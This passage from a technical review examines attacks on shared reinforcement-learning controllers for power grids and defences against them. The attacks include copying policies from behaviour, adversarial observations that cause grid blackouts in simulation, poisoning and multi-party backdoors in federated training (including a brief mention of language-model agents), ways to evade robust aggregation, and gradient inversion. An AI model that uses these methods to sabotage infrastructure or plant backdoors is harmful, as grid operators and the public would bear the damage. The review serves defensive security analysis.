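| PPO2, a more cautious relative of A2C | 75 | 113 | 174 |

With 5,000 observations, a change fooled the original policy at about a third of the steps. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the improvement to greater overlap between the data behind the two policies. A thousand observations cover only two full episodes, and a good controller keeps the pole nearly upright for most of them. The copy therefore has to extrapolate to states where the pole leans, which leads to adversarial examples that don't fool the original. More observations cover more of these states. The A2C result suggests that the benefit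 can level off, since doubling the observations from 2,500 to 5,000 added only five successes.

The attacker needed only a rough copy of the policy. Behzadan and Hsu stopped training their copies before the copies could balance the pole well. In a second experiment, they used these copies to train an attacker that chose when to interfere and which action to provoke. Six to eleven interferences per episode made the target lose at least 477 of a possible 500 points, even when the copy came from 1,000 observations. But they assumed that every attempt to provoke an action succeeded, so the experiment shows only that an attacker can use a rough copy to find the most damaging moment to strike. The table shows how often such a copy also produces a false reading that provokes the intended action.

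Chen and colleagues found in Pong that adversarial examples made on a copy worked against the target more often when both had been trained with the same method. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked policies that learn robot tasks from demonstrations. White-box attacks, which use the target's parameters, reduced average task success by at least 65% for every task and training method. Attacks transferred from another model reduced it by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks. We can't tell how much access to the parameters helped by comparing a minimum with maximums, but the transfer results show that an attacker can sometimes do nearly all the damage without that access.

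*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares an attack without querying or even observing the target. It infers the controller's safety limit from prerecorded demonstrations of safe behaviour, then trains a stand-in controller and uses it to find misleading observations. If this approach worked on a power grid, an archive of normal operating records could be as useful to an attacker as the policy.

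An attacker may not need to falsify readings either. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share an environment with the target but take no part in its task. The bystanders learned to make the target fail even though they could not see its parameters, its rewards or the full state of the environment. They cut its win rate by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving scenarios. A large electricity customer on A's grid would be in a similar position to these bystanders.

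However, the bystanders needed a lot of practice. On one map, training took 2 million episodes with the target present. If an episode on a real grid lasted a day, that would take more than 5,000 years, and A would presumably notice the failures. An attacker would therefore have to practise in a simulator, which would need a substitute for A's controller.

### What a policy reveals about its environment and training

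In the floor-plan study by Pan and colleagues, an attacker needed to know a lot in advance to extract private facts from a policy. The test plans were grids of 49 cells, each either wall or open space. The attacker could query the policy and knew the reward, the robot's possible observations and actions, where it might start, the outer walls, and the rules that every plan obeyed, such as inner walls being one cell thick. The attack searches for a plan in which a robot acting optimally would behave most like the target.

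When the attacker could see the probability of every action, it recovered an average of 95.83% of the 49 cells, getting about two wrong. For robots trained by another method, it saw only the chosen action and recovered 89.55%, getting about five wrong. Trying random plans that obeyed the rules recovered 69% and 61% of cells respectively, so the attacker's prior knowledge accounted for a good part of the result.

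Pan and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a short list of possible environments. They ran each policy in every candidate environment and trained a classifier to compare the scores. It picked the right one of six robot configurations about 82% of the time, and the right one of five road surfaces 94% of the time. B could do the same with A's policy file and a list of standard transformers or cable types. B could not do it by watching A's battery, because the method requires running the policy in environments the attacker chooses.

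The leak occurs partly because policies memorise their training environments. One robot kept following its old route around obstacles after the researchers had removed them. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies that work in many environments would reveal less about any one of them, though they did not test this. If they are right, A could reduce the leak by training on many simulated grids, and the policy might also work better for B.

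Behaviour can also reveal how an operator trained its policy. In *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inferred training settings from observed states and actions, with more than 90% accuracy for one common method on Cart-Pole. They did this partly by generating states in which differently trained controllers would respond differently, which again requires being able to query the policy. *Empirical study of privacy inference attack against deep reinforcement learning models* (2023) reports a high success rate in inferring a policy's inputs from its recorded behaviour. A competitor might learn this way that A's controller uses, for example, a weather forecast. Training settings and choices of input are part of what A paid for, and they would help a rival build a controller.

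### What the policy itself adds for an attacker on a power grid

Only one of these studies tested controllers designed for infrastructure. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used controllers entered in a competition to run a simulated transmission network. The main test network had 36 substations and 59 power lines. The controller reroutes power and adjusts generators at each five-minute step, and a run lasts at most 864 steps, or three days. Every 50 steps, the attacker can disconnect one line from a set of about a sixth of the lines, which excludes those whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

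The attackers were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for causing damage. In the white-box case, the attacker trained against the controller it would later attack. In the black-box case, it trained against a different controller. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attacker practised on | Attack on the competition winner | Attack on the third-placed controller | Attack on a weak baseline |
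|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 790 | 451 | 128 |
| Competition winner | 18 | 98 | 27 |
| Third-placed controller | 118 | 186 | 27 |
| Weak baseline | 444 | 409 | 25 |

Having the real policy helped the attacker greatly against the winner. The attacker that had practised on that policy caused a blackout after 18 steps, or an hour and a half. The best attacker that had practised on a substitute took 118 steps, nearly ten hours, which might give human operators time to step in. Against the third-placed controller, however, the attacker that had practised on the winner caused a blackout in 98 steps, while the one that had practised on the target itself needed 186. Against the baseline, the choice of practice controller made almost no difference.

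In principle, having the target's policy cannot hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. The reversal probably arose because training against a strong substitute forced the attacker to find the lines that matter most to the network, which are the same whoever controls it. Pan, Lee and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and argue that keeping the code or training method secret is not a sufficient defence. The quality of the substitute mattered a lot, though. In a separate test on the winner, cutting lines at random caused a blackout after 55 steps, much sooner than the attacker trained on the weak baseline did.

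The comparison measures the advantage of practising on an exact copy of the policy, rather than of knowing its parameters. The white-box attacker had access to the parameters, but its training method needed only to run the controller and observe the results. An operator that shares its policy as a sealed program, with the parameters hidden, therefore still gives an attacker this advantage. All the attackers could also practise on an accurate simulation of the network. An outsider without one would have a harder time than these results suggest, with or without the policy.

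### What withholding the policy buys

The experiments suggest that the benefit to A of withholding the file depends on how quickly an observer accumulates observations and how much the observer can see. They do not support the conclusion that A has little to lose by handing over the file if observers can copy the policy from behaviour alone.

A controller that acts every five minutes produces 5,000 observations in about 17 days. One that acts every hour takes about seven months. Both periods are short compared with the working life of a battery, so A only delays a patient observer. The delay is more useful if A retrains often, because some of the observer's data then comes from a controller that A has since replaced.

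Longer observation is less helpful for learning how A handles rare events. Someone who watches for a year has about a 5% chance of seeing how the controller responds to a once-in-twenty-years transformer failure. With the file, B could simulate the failure at once and repeat it under a thousand variations. Behaviour in emergencies may be the most valuable part of a policy to a competitor, and the most useful to someone planning an attack. Copies made from ordinary observations are also likely to be least accurate in emergencies, because those observations include so few of them. Behzadan and Hsu's copies from two episodes were poor at predicting the policy's response to a leaning pole for the same reason.

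The attackers in these experiments could see much more than B would see of A's battery. Chen and colleagues let the attacker observe every state and action, and Behzadan and Hsu also let it observe the rewards. By subtracting its own draw from the transformer's total, B might learn that A is drawing 7 units, but this could be a demand of 5 with the battery charging at 2, or a demand of 9 with the battery discharging at 2. B does not know A's charge level either. It could try to separate demand from charging by looking for sudden jumps in the total, then estimate the charge level by adding up the charging over time, but the errors would also accumulate.

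What outsiders can observe differs between industries. They can track a satellite's manoeuvres from the ground, but they cannot see its fuel gauge or its operator's list of customers waiting for service. *Snooping Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies attackers with a different partial view, who cannot interact with the target's environment and only eavesdrop on the target's actions and rewards. An intruder in an operator's data systems, however, may find the complete records of states and actions that the experiments assume an attacker has. Withholding the policy from B therefore protects A much better against B than against such an intruder.

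It is unclear how well the copying results carry over to a real plant. Cart-Pole has four readings and two possible actions, while the simplified transmission network in Pan, Lee and colleagues' study has about 10²¹ possible layouts. A copier would need far more data to cover even a small part of that range. But a real plant spends most of its time in a few familiar conditions, so a copy might do well on ordinary days after modest observation. None of these studies copied an infrastructure controller from its behaviour. The substitutes in the grid study came from other competitors, and the attackers there did well without copying anything.

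The evidence favours A withholding the policy from a partner that can see only total power flows, most strongly when the policy contains well-tested responses to emergencies. Withholding it adds much less protection if the partner already has A's detailed records and a good model of the grid.

### Randomised actions, watermarks and hardening

To make behaviour harder to copy, Behzadan and Hsu sketch a controller that chooses at random among all actions whose Q-values are within a set tolerance of the best. With A's evening Q-values (−40 for discharging, −55 for waiting, −90 for charging) and a tolerance of 20 points, the battery would discharge or wait, but never charge. If it chose evenly between the two, A would lose an average of 7.5 points per decision, a large loss at the hour when the battery is most useful.

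Behzadan and Hsu did not test this idea, and Chen and colleagues also left a similar idea for later work. Randomizing would probably slow a copier without stopping one. After enough observations, B would see that A discharges about half the time in such states, and could copy the mixture. If A chooses better actions more often, B can also infer the gaps between Q-values from the action frequencies, as the theory showed, whereas if A chooses evenly, B learns only which actions fall within the tolerance.

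*Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) tries to avoid the loss of performance by training a group of policies that each perform nearly as well as possible, but whose combined demonstrations teach an observer a bad policy. For example, A might alternate between a policy that charges at one in the morning and another that charges at four, using them on different nights. An observer who learned from all the nights together might produce a controller that charges at both times or at neither. Sorting the nights into two groups could defeat this simple version. None of these methods protects a policy that A has handed over, because B can run it as often as it likes and may be able to switch off the randomness.

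A *watermark* is a hidden mark that lets an owner prove where a policy came from. Early watermarks for policies taught the controller a secret response to unusual situations, as a backdoor does. Chen and colleagues put such watermarks into Cart-Pole controllers and then copied the controllers. The copies balanced the pole as well as the originals but lacked the watermark, because they had learned only from normal states, where the secret response never appeared.

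Newer watermarks are built into a policy's ordinary behaviour. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) replace the small random variations that many policies add to their actions with variations that look equally random at each step but follow a secret pattern over time. Someone with the key can detect the pattern in video of the robot moving. In tests on a real wheeled robot, detection was strong in runs of 50 seconds, or about 1,000 actions, with no visible loss of performance. Attempts to hide the mark by adding noise either failed or made the robot perform worse. For larger robot models, *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) proposes a mark that an owner can check from action commands alone.

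For a battery that acts every five minutes, 1,000 actions would take about three and a half days, which is acceptable for investigating a theft. But Amir and colleagues' method works only with a randomised policy. The mark is in the source of the random variations, not in the parameters, so B could replace that source if it received the policy as a file. The researchers say that training a copy might remove the mark, but they did not test this.

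*Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) addresses copying of language-model systems that assign tasks to other programs. It places a watermark in choices between options that work equally well, so that a copier also learns the mark. On tasks absent from the copier's training data, the owner recovered 28% and 37% of the mark in two tests, compared with 10% and 7% for an earlier method. A battery controller has similar choices when two hours of the night have the same price, but it may not have many, and a mark that survives only in part takes longer to prove.

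A watermark helps A only after a theft, and only if A can observe the suspected copy and has a contract or a court to enforce its claim. It does not stop someone from using the copy to plan an attack. Hardening the controller against attack does not depend on secrecy. Pan, Lee and colleagues retrained the competition winner while an attacker repeatedly cut lines. Under attack, the average time to a blackout rose from 46 steps to 333. Without an attack, the retrained controller completed every three-day run and operated the grid more economically. The researchers did not train a new attacker against the hardened controller, and such an attacker might find weaknesses that the first one missed.

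## Experiments on accepting policies and updates from others

Operators that share policies also receive them. If A accepts a policy or an update from B, A's battery will act partly on numbers that B's computers produced, and A cannot see how. A malicious partner, or an outsider who has broken into B, can plant a backdoor in the shared policy or make it perform badly, which researchers call *poisoning*. The harm comes from the numbers, so a file can be harmful even if it contains no malicious code.

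### Why one participant can move an average

Suppose five operators train a policy together and a coordinator averages their updates. For one of the policy's parameters, four honest operators send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious fifth sends −10. The four honest changes average 1.05, which would raise the parameter, but the average of all five is (4.2 − 10) / 5 = −1.16, which lowers it.

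*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the average is fragile because every update counts equally, however extreme it is. An attacker who knows the other four numbers can choose the result. Those numbers add up to 4.2, so the fifth operator can make the average −3 by sending 5 × (−3) − 4.2 = −19.2. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues (2022) apply this calculation to every parameter to pull a controller towards a policy that the attacker trained in advance. They give cellular operators that each learn from their own customers as an example of such a network.

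An update of −19.2 among values near 1 would be easy to notice. A participant can attract less attention by following the training procedure but using false experience. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) let an attacker alter the rewards that one participant receives, as someone could by feeding false signals to a sensor. In most of their tests, the sum of the squared changes to a whole sequence of rewards could not exceed 1. In Cart-Pole, which gives 1 point per step, this limit allows a change of only 0.1 per step when spread evenly over 100 steps.

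One such participant was enough to damage training in groups of three or four. When the attacker could make changes 100 times as large, one participant could poison a group of 100. With the small changes, attackers who made up a fixed proportion of the group succeeded on Cart-Pole whether it had 4 members or 100, so growing does not make a federation safer if attackers join at the same rate as honest operators. Ma and colleagues report the losses as learning curves, not percentages. For the simpler of their two training methods, the curves show clear damage on Cart-Pole and much less on a similar balancing task. Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, added robust training methods to the comparison and again found that the attack consistently lowered performance.

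As a defence, Ma and colleagues had the coordinator run each submitted policy for ten episodes and give more weight to those that scored well. This is sounder than Haider and Mason's scheme, in which farms report their own rewards. The defence recovered part of the loss in groups of two, but a simulated running robot remained vulnerable. A coordinator for power grids would need a simulator accurate enough to score every member's policy.

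*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor in a policy trained in it, without reading or changing the rewards. The resulting policies behaved dangerously on real robots. An operator that declines its partner's policy but trains its own in the partner's simulator is therefore still exposed.

### Replacing the mean with the median

The simplest robust rule is for the coordinator to take the median of the five numbers for each parameter. With the malicious update included, the sorted list is −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, and the median is 1.0, close to the average of the four honest updates, 1.05. The table shows the results when the fifth operator sends other values.

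| Fifth operator sends | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.16 | 1.0 |
| −1,000 | −199.16 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 200.84 | 1.1 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The attacker can move the mean anywhere but can only move the median between 1.0 and 1.1. Bhowmick and colleagues also found the median harder to attack, and their attack on it did less damage. Other rules work similarly. A *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 1.0 here. *Krum* compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours.

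A small influence can still accumulate. By always pushing down, the attacker lowers the result from 1.05 to 1.0 in each round. Over 30 rounds with similar numbers, these reductions add up to 1.5, which is more than one round of honest progress, and the attacker can do the same to thousands of parameters at once. The attacker can move the median further when the honest updates differ more. If they were 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, the attacker could place the median anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4.

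The median gives no protection against a malicious majority. If three of the five operators send −10, the median is −10. Designers of robust rules therefore commonly assume, as *ProDiGy* (2025) does, that fewer than half the participants are malicious. A rule called FLTrust instead relies on a small trusted data set that the coordinator holds, but that data must represent every operator's grid. If only A and B take part, the median doesn't protect them, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

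Honest operators with unusual grids also suffer. Suppose the fifth operator is B, whose large factory needs a change of −0.5. The median is still 1.0, as it was when a malicious operator sent −10, so B receives a policy suited to the other operators' suburban grids. *RAIN* (2026) notes that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum break down when honest updates are diverse or when participants add noise for privacy. This is a serious drawback for operators that join a federation to learn about rare events. If only one member has seen a transformer fail on a cold evening, the rule may discard its update as an outlier.

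*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) tests robust rules for combining updates on a system much like A's and B's. Four simulated microgrids with batteries learn to detect and resist false measurements. They share only the part of their neural networks that interprets readings, and each keeps the part that chooses actions to itself. The coordinator trims extreme values from the updates and gives more weight to microgrids with high rewards and few false alarms. This reduced the error in the combined update by 98.62% compared with plain averaging.

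The malicious updates in that test were easy to spot because they were roughly 22 to 131 times the size of honest ones. The mathematical guarantee that Peivand and Nosratabadi cite requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious, so it doesn't hold if even one of four microgrids is. Like the dairy farms, each microgrid also reports its own scores and could exaggerate them. The benefit of sharing was mixed. On the larger test grid, it raised the share of attacks detected from 54.56% to 55.28%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 8.8% to 14.2%. Sharing helped most clearly when a policy moved to a microgrid it had not trained on, where detection fell by 1.61 percentage points instead of 5.36. An operator that never expects to move a policy might reasonably decide that sharing isn't worth the risk.

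### Robust rules against careful attackers

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* tests less conspicuous attacks, with 9 malicious participants out of 30. Its attack is designed to turn the combined update in the wrong direction, whereas earlier attacks were mostly designed to change it as much as possible. On Cart-Pole, the average score under FedPG-BR, a robust rule designed for reinforcement learning, fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. When the attackers knew the rule but could not see the honest updates, the score was 242.6. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the score under the median rule fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

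The proposed defence divides the participants into five groups, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. In use, the controller runs all five policies and takes the action most of them choose. On Cart-Pole, this restored FedPG-BR's score to 500 under the same attack, and the defence worked when 40% of the participants were malicious.

The defence's guarantee covers far fewer attackers than the nine in the experiment. The proof assumes that one malicious member is enough to control a group's vote. If all five groups would otherwise have agreed, two malicious members can turn a 5–0 vote into 3–2, which leaves the action unchanged, but a third could reverse it. The guarantee covers one malicious member if the honest vote would have been 4–1, and none if it would have been 3–2. Groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable in the experiment, which suggests that the defence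 worked because the robust rules resisted the attackers inside most of the groups.

A battery's charging rate is a continuous quantity, so policies cannot simply vote on it. The controller instead takes the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the five proposed actions. With K groups and n′ malicious participants, where n′ is less than K/2, the attack can shift the final action by at most

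2w(K − n′) / (K − 2n′)

where w is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack. If the five policies normally agree to within 0.5 kilowatts and two participants are malicious, the limit is 2 × 0.5 × 3 / 1 = 3 kilowatts. That is six times the normal disagreement, which might be acceptable for a large battery but not for a small one.

*When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, October 2026) describes an attack that often defeats the grouped defence. Zheng and Chen placed 10 malicious participants among 30, two in each of five groups. These participants trained normally in most situations and interfered in only a few, about 5.7% of steps in one test. They did not need to know the other participants' updates or the coordinator's rule. On Lunar Lander, the grouped defence lost an average of 219 points with FedPG-BR, 176 with the median and 174 with the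 trimmed mean.

The attack was much less reliable elsewhere. On Cart-Pole, groups that used the median lost only about 9 points, and in one Lunar Lander test without groups, the attacked policies scored 57 points higher than the others. Each figure averages only three runs, but the results suggest that an operator should rely on the guarantee, which covers two attackers, rather than on the earlier success against nine.

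Zheng and Chen also tried checking each participant's updates over many rounds. Their strictest check caught 97.5% to 98.5% of the malicious updates but also rejected 22.7% to 31.8% of the honest ones. The attack still lowered performance by up to 82 points, and the check itself lowered performance by about 11% when there were no attackers. A federation of power companies using this check would lose roughly a quarter of its honest updates and still not be fully protected from the attack.

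### Backdoors in several pieces

Several participants can each contribute a harmless-looking part of a backdoor. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a maze. If a malicious participant trained a policy in a maze where an obstacle blocks the shortest route, the policy would learn to take a long detour. Someone who tested the policy in the real maze might notice the detour and reject the policy. If two attackers instead each train a policy with half of the obstacle, both policies still get past it and stay close to the shortest route. A recipient that learns from both policies acts as if the whole obstacle were there and takes the detour.

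The main experiments used the video games Breakout and Seaquest. Participants trained separately, shared their policies and averaged the policies' probabilities for each action. Each attacker's policy contained one fragment of the backdoor, tied to a different part of what the controller observes. When the full trigger appeared, the recipient's paddle missed the ball in Breakout or its submarine dived uncontrollably in Seaquest. Scores were much lower with the trigger, and the attack did about as much damage as an earlier one in which a single participant hid the whole backdoor.

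Gao and colleagues publish score curves but no success rates, and they did not test a detector. Their claim that fragments are harder to detect therefore depends on the maze results and their reasoning. Their proof is also weaker than the title suggests. It shows that the assembled policy differs from the intended one by at most 2LB, where L measures how sharply the policy responds to changes in its inputs and B limits the size of the inputs. Two sets of action probabilities can never differ by more than 2 on this scale, so the bound is informative only if LB is below 1. Averaging also dilutes each fragment, and the experiments provide better evidence than the proof that the backdoor survives this dilution.

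Two papers have measured how often related attacks succeed. In *BLAST* (2025), a backdoor against a team of cooperating controllers succeeded up to 84.4% of the time even with part of the attack switched off. Poisoning more of the training raised the success rate but made the attack easier to notice. *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) tested a backdoor distributed among language-model agents. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases with little change in ordinary accuracy, though language models work very differently from a battery controller.

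Inspecting one policy at a time misses such a backdoor because no single policy contains it. A would have to test the combined policy after each round that changes it, and even then would have to find the trigger. A could quickly check the action in each of the 240 states of the earlier example's policy. But if the policy also observed the last 24 hourly prices, each in one of ten bands, there would be 10²⁴ price histories to try.

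### Hiding updates or inspecting them

Secure aggregation would show the coordinator only the sum of the five updates, which is −5.8 in the example with the malicious −10. The same sum could come from five operators that each sent −1.16, so the coordinator cannot calculate a median, drop an extreme value or tell who sent it. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out that robust rules typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. A coordinator with that access can attempt gradient inversion.

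Robust aggregation rules may make participants' data easier to reconstruct. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), an eavesdropper reconstructed the data more accurately when the coordinator used rules such as Krum or the median than when it used no defence. In Krum's case, this is probably because the rule passes on a single participant's update without mixing it with the others.

Dividing operators into groups offers a partial compromise between hiding individual updates and resisting malicious ones. The guarantee in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* treats any group with a malicious member as compromised, so it holds however each group combines its updates. Each of five groups could use secure aggregation and plain averaging, and a unanimous vote would still withstand two malicious participants. The coordinator would see five sums, not the individual updates. However,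 three attackers in different groups might be enough to control the vote, and every operator would have to hold five policies, which gives a thief more to steal.

Robust rules can also run on encrypted updates, as *PRoVeFL* (2026) showed with Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. In an image-recognition test, accuracy stayed near 90% with up to 40% of participants malicious, about the same as without encryption. The encryption requires more computing, which may matter little for a policy of 4,500 parameters. But encryption only hides the updates and does not improve the rule, so a careful attacker or an honest outlier would still cause the same problems.

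### Accepting values, prices and plans

Attackers can also mislead others with smaller messages. In Ma and colleagues' study, attackers facing methods with a value function trained two value functions, a false one to send to the coordinator and a true one to guide the attack. A false value function could easily keep A's battery idle. In the earlier example, a tenth of the battery was worth 3 points at one o'clock, so A gained by discharging that tenth at noon whenever the price was above 10.8. If a partner's value function valued it at 10 points instead, the threshold would rise to 10 × 0.9 / 0.25 = 36. The price never exceeds 14 in the dairy-farm simulation, so the battery would never discharge.

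A can catch this lie with a simple calculation. A tenth of the battery delivers 0.25 units, which saves at most 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 points, so a difference of 10 points is impossible unless an overload is likely. A liar who stayed within the limit could raise the threshold only to 12.6, which would cost A some income but leave the battery useful. There is no comparable test for one parameter among 4,500, because its effect depends on all the others.

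Prices are even easier to check. The price of transformer capacity should be zero when there is spare capacity, so A can compare the price with a meter reading from the transformer. A can also limit its response. Under the cost curve from the earlier example, if A never frees more than 20 kilowatts, its cost cannot exceed 600, however high a false price goes. A falsely low price is more dangerous physically because it could lead both operators to charge at once. If each operator has a fixed limit of 6 units, together they cannot exceed the transformer's limit of 12, whatever the price.

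Peivand and Nosratabadi build a similar limit into how microgrids exchange power. Each microgrid submits a capped request, and the flow between two of them is half the difference between their requests. With a cap of 4 megawatts, a microgrid that requests 4 megawatts when it needs nothing can shift the flow by only 2 megawatts.

Plans have a different weakness, because a partner can announce one action and take another. B might promise to draw 5 units and then draw 9. Sun and Wang (2026) explain in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that filtering messages does not help, because the harm comes from the action and the message may look normal. They also prove that no learning method can certify a team's safety from publicly visible results alone when a compromised member can behave well while others are watching. A year of kept promises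 is therefore weak evidence about what B, or an intruder in B's systems, would do on the coldest evening. A meter and an automatic breaker on B's connection would enforce the 6-unit limit whatever B had announced.

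## Experiments on exchanging gradients, values or outputs instead of policies

An operator that wants to learn with others but keep its policy private can send gradients, Q-values or the policy's outputs on agreed test cases. Most experiments on these substitutes measure whether the sender's operating records leak, and few measure whether a recipient could rebuild the policy. A method that does well in most of these experiments could therefore still reveal the sender's policy.

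### Reconstructing records from gradients

An attacker can recover a single record from the gradient of a simple Q-function by division, but usually has to search for it when the network is larger. The attacker guesses a record, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one A sent, often repeating these steps thousands of times. The search requires the network's current parameters, which the coordinator has.

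*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) describes an attack that reconstructs training records from gradients, tested on simulated robots that move around a home to get a better view of an object. Each record contained a colour image, a depth image, four numbers marking the object's position and one of seven movements. From 240 gradients, each computed from one record, the attack identified every movement correctly. The reconstructed colour images were recognisable, with a typical error of about 9% of the brightness range for one training method. The network was untrained, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs small batches.

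In December 2025, He and Anle attacked a federation of three participants, each of which sends a coordinator the gradients of a value function, in this case a Q-network. They describe their study as the first of its kind, although Li and colleagues had published two years earlier. The attacker can read the gradients as they arrive and holds 0.3% of the training data, about 3,000 of a million records. A curious partner such as B could easily have that many similar records.

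The extra data helps the attacker reject pseudo-solutions, the wrong records that also match the gradient. He and Anle add three penalties to the search for this purpose:

- The guessed state should be close to the average state in the attacker's data.
- The guessed reward should lie between the lowest and highest possible rewards.
- The guessed next state should match the prediction of a model that the attacker has trained on its data.

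For A's battery, the second penalty would apply to a positive reward, since rewards there start at zero and only fall. The third would apply to a record in which the battery charges while its stored energy drops.

When He and Anle repeated the search from ten random starting points, the penalties reduced the average distance between the answers by 62% for the video game Breakout but only 19% for a simulated four-legged robot. The smaller reduction for the robot suggests that a gradient already narrows down a short list of readings, such as the robot's or those in a battery record, quite well, whereas an image leaves more room for error.

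The attack did not depend heavily on the outside data either. For a simulated two-legged robot, the search recovered 77% of actions without the third penalty, 88% when the attacker trained its model on 3,000 records, and 91% when it used all one million. A would therefore gain little by keeping old records from B.

### How much noise costs

The usual defence is to add random noise to each gradient before sending it. He and Anle tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The table gives the variance of the noise. The square root of the variance is the typical size of the number added to each gradient entry, so a variance of 0.01 means typical noise of 0.1.

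| Noise variance | Policy's score | Actions recovered | Mean squared error of recovered states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.5 | 81% | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001 | 90.5 | 78% | 0.00012 |
| 0.001 | 73.5 | 63% | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 20.3 | 2% | 0.29 |

Noise hurts both the training program and the attacker because they rely on the same numbers. At a variance of 0.001, the policy scores 23% less than at the lowest noise level, and the attacker still recovers most of the actions. At 0.01, the attack largely fails, but the policy's score drops by 63%. None of the five noise settings gives an operator both a good policy and private records. The pattern was the same for two other simulated robots and for a second type of noise.

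The figures for reconstructed actions need some caution because Hopper's actions are continuous, and He and Anle do not say how close a reconstruction had to be to count as correct. The error in the recovered states does not depend on such a threshold, and it rises more than a hundredfold as the variance increases from 0.001 to 0.01.

A also could not copy these settings to its battery. He and Anle call the noise differential privacy, but they neither limit the size of the gradients nor calculate an ε. If the gradients of A's network were ten times as large, the same noise would hide much less.

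The trade-off should be milder in a large federation, because independent noise partly cancels in the average. When three participants each added noise of variance 0.0001, the noise in the average had a variance of about 0.00003, and the policy scored 90.5. If 300 participants each added noise of variance 0.01, the average would be equally noisy, but the individual gradients the coordinator received would be as noisy as those in the fourth row. A federation of mobile phones could reach that size, but a federation of five dairy farms would be too small to benefit in this way.

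### Small batches and ordered gradients

Averaging a gradient over more records makes the search harder. For Hopper, going from one record to ten raised the state error without added noise from 0.0000012 to 0.0003 and the search time from 17 to 91 seconds. Noise of variance 0.001 still caused a larger error than this. In the video game Pong, where each state is an image, the error rose from 0.000008 to 0.044, and the attack often failed with more than three records.

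The error for a single Hopper record is almost the same as the error at the lowest noise level in the table, so the noise tests probably used single records too, which is the easiest case for the attacker. An operator that sends gradients from larger batches might need less noise than the table implies, but He and Anle did not test noise and larger batches together.

Batches in ordinary training commonly contain dozens or hundreds of records, so single-record gradients are unusual. They are plausible when a controller has to learn from each step as it happens, as a robot might. A battery that acts every five minutes produces 288 records a day, but A does not have to send a gradient after each one. A could wait until midnight and send one gradient computed from all 288, a far larger batch than any in these tests. A would then learn more slowly, which matters little if the grid changes over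 months.

This is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee, because the gradient of a 4,500-parameter network could still determine a day's records, and search methods are improving. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a neural network in advance to reconstruct camera images and actions from gradients. The attacker needs example recordings from similar tasks to train it. The attacker then processes a participant's gradients in order and uses each reconstructed image to help reconstruct the next, because a robot's view changes little between steps.

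In rooms that were not in its training data, the attack recovered nearly every action and produced images with a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range. Each image took 3 to 4.5 milliseconds. This speed matters for a fleet of robots but would hardly help an attacker targeting a battery, because He and Anle's slower search, at 17 seconds per record, could already process a day of five-minute records in about 80 minutes.

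The use of order is more relevant because a battery's records are linked more tightly than video frames. Apart from losses, the energy stored at one step is the energy stored at the previous step plus whatever the battery charged. An attacker who recovered most of a day's records could fill in many of the others. Bhujel and colleagues suggest defences may have to protect the whole sequence. They assume the participant sends a separate gradient for every step, and note that combining several training steps before sending may remove some of the structure the attack uses.

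### What the encryption test assumed

Encryption avoids the trade-off in principle, because it hides the gradients without changing their sum. He and Anle tested homomorphic encryption, which lets a coordinator add numbers it cannot read. They call it insufficient for a perfect defence in their main text but effective in their appendix, and their figures support the appendix. With encryption, the error in the recovered Hopper states was 0.79, higher than with the strongest noise, and the policy scored 93.7.

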